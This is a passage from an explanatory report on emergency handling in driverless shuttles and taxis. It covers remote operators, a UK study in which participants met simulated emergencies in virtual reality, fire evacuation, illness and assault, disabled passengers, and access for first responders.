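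The most important measure is to keep emergency calls out of the ordinary queue, so that a passenger with chest pain does not have to wait while staff handle routine requests from other shuttles, such as those about traffic lights. The control room can let emergency calls interrupt other work, or keep one person free to answer them. That person must not take on routine requests on busy days, because that is when an emergency call is likely to be missed.

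### What a missing driver leaves to the passengers

The most detailed British study of such emergencies is the Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services (APS) to perform* (2025). Loughborough University and the research company Lacuna Agency recruited 91 people, including ten children who came with their parents, and deliberately included disabled, older and pregnant people. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in a simulated self-driving taxi, alone or in groups of four.

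Each experienced three of six emergencies:

- A stranger tries to open the door while the taxi waits at a red light.
- A fellow passenger, whom the participant does not know, becomes ill.
- The taxi misses its stop and tries to let the passenger out further away.
- Flooding and a barricade block the road.
- The taxi catches fire and stops, but the doors do not open.
- Another vehicle hits the taxi from behind.

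The scenes lasted only 10 to 15 s, and the researchers repeated them so that participants could say aloud what they would do and what they would need. The study is therefore useful for identifying tasks and obstacles, but it cannot show how long an evacuation takes or how people behave in real smoke.

In an ordinary taxi, the driver notices that something is wrong, judges how serious it is, decides whether to call the emergency services, pulls over and reassures everyone, so passengers can be mostly passive. Without a driver, passengers depend on the vehicle's alerts to learn that there is a problem, and then have to help assess it. A shuttle complicates this further because, unlike in most taxis, the passengers are usually strangers and none of them is obviously in charge.

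With nobody from the company aboard, the work could be divided like this:

| Emergency | The vehicle | The remote operator | People on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke or fire | Detects it, stops, releases the doors, tells passengers to leave | Calls the fire service and guides passengers away from traffic | Help anyone who cannot get out alone |
| Sudden illness | Opens a call and stops where an ambulance can reach it | Calls the ambulance and talks somebody through first aid | Give first aid |
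| Assault or threat | Provides a discreet alarm and records the cabin | Speaks to those aboard, calls the police, chooses where to stop | Get the victim away, if they safely can |
| Collision | Stops, stays still and reports the impact | Checks on everyone and calls for help | Treat injuries |
| Flooded or blocked road | Stops before it enters the water | Finds another route or sends another vehicle | Help passengers change vehicles |

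When the company removes its staff, the duties in the last column fall to other passengers, passers-by or the emergency services. A passenger travelling alone late at night may have none of them nearby.

### Fire and evacuation

A fire leaves the least time, so the vehicle has to start the evacuation before anybody answers a call. It should stop, hold its brakes, release the doors and tell everyone, aloud and in text, to get out. In the Stavanger tunnel, driving on is better if the bus still can, because it would take passengers out of the smoke. Driving the full 800 m at 40 km/h would take 72 s.

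Doors need a release that works without electricity, software or a network, as the emergency handles on the Las Vegas shuttle were designed to, and that a passenger in a wheelchair can reach. Opening the doors may not be enough for that passenger, because a powered ramp may fail along with the vehicle's other systems. If nobody is there to carry them or lower the ramp by hand, they may be unable to leave a burning vehicle even with the doors open.

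A remote operator can check the outside cameras and direct people to the pavement instead of the traffic lane. The operator can also count the passengers if the cameras still work and smoke has not filled the cabin. Staff should practise with the picture switched off, because they may have only a voice link.

### Illness and assault

After a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for every minute without resuscitation. A remote operator who answers at once can call an ambulance, give its crew the exact location and coach another passenger through chest compressions. If the patient is alone, the operator can only unlock the doors and use a loudspeaker to try to get help from people nearby.

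Stopping is usually right in a medical emergency but may be wrong during an assault. If the shuttle stops on an empty road, it traps the victim with the attacker, while the next busy stop could offer witnesses and a way out. The vehicle cannot easily tell a fight from a noisy group of friends, so a person has to decide whether to stop. A passenger under threat also needs a way to raise the alarm without the attacker noticing, because an intercom that loudly answers "How can I help?" could make matters worse.

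A stranger at the door poses a similar problem, but from outside the vehicle. Locked doors protect the passenger, but the taxi cannot drive away through a red light, as a frightened human driver might. The passenger should still be able to get out and run, so the vehicle can keep the outer handle locked while the inner one works. The operator can tell the stranger through the outside speaker that the police are on their way.

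The British pilot scheme requires operators to have systems that detect and respond to problems with passengers during a journey, and the Department for Transport will review how operators monitor the inside of the vehicle. A call button alone would not meet the detection requirement, because a passenger who has fainted cannot press it.

### Disabled passengers

A remote operator's instructions have to be both spoken and shown on a screen, because deaf passengers cannot use a voice link and blind passengers cannot see an arrow on a screen. Passengers should also be able to reply by text or a simple button. An autistic passenger may struggle with flashing lights, a siren and a stranger's voice all at once.

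Other passengers may need physical help, such as having a wheelchair secured, being steadied on the step, or, for an older passenger, getting up after a hard stop. Level boarding and automatic wheelchair restraints can replace some of this help. For the rest, the company needs staff who can reach the vehicle. A response team in the middle of a 12 km route may have to travel up to 6 km, which takes just over 14 minutes at an average of 25 km/h. Passengers can wait that long for help with a jammed ramp, but not with a fire.

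Hosts such as those planned for Stavanger are the obvious answer. The planned loop passes a hospital, so the bus is likely to carry a higher than usual proportion of people who need help. A company could also put hosts only on certain trips, such as late evenings and school runs, or let passengers book one. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, public services must not put disabled people at a disadvantage, so treating the host as an optional comfort would be risky if some passengers cannot evacuate without one.

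### The first firefighter at the door

An arriving fire or ambulance crew may not realise that the vehicle has no driver. Britain will not require an outward sign on the vehicle to show this. The Department for Transport's guidance for first responders relies on visible sensors, lists of number plates and a marker in the vehicle database to identify it. The crew then has to make sure the vehicle will not move while they are working around it, which could mean contacting the company to have it stopped remotely.

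The department recommends a single emergency contact who is available whenever the vehicles are running or parked in a public place. Highways Magazine reports that companies' incident plans should also explain how responders get into the vehicle. The contact and the plan don't help much if a power cut has jammed the company's telephone lines or broken the link to the vehicle. Responders need a physical switch that immobilises the vehicle, in the same place on every vehicle in the fleet, and they need to have tried it beforehand.

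Moving a damaged vehicle also raises a question of liability. When a pilot vehicle drives itself, the company may be liable, depending on the circumstances, and the insurer may have to pay. A police officer or firefighter who takes manual control becomes responsible for the vehicle's movements until they hand it to somebody else or back to the automated system. They must then confirm that the handover worked, which a bus driver in one of the Japanese ministry's cases failed to do. Emergency crews should not have to learn this procedure at the roadside while looking after an injured passenger.
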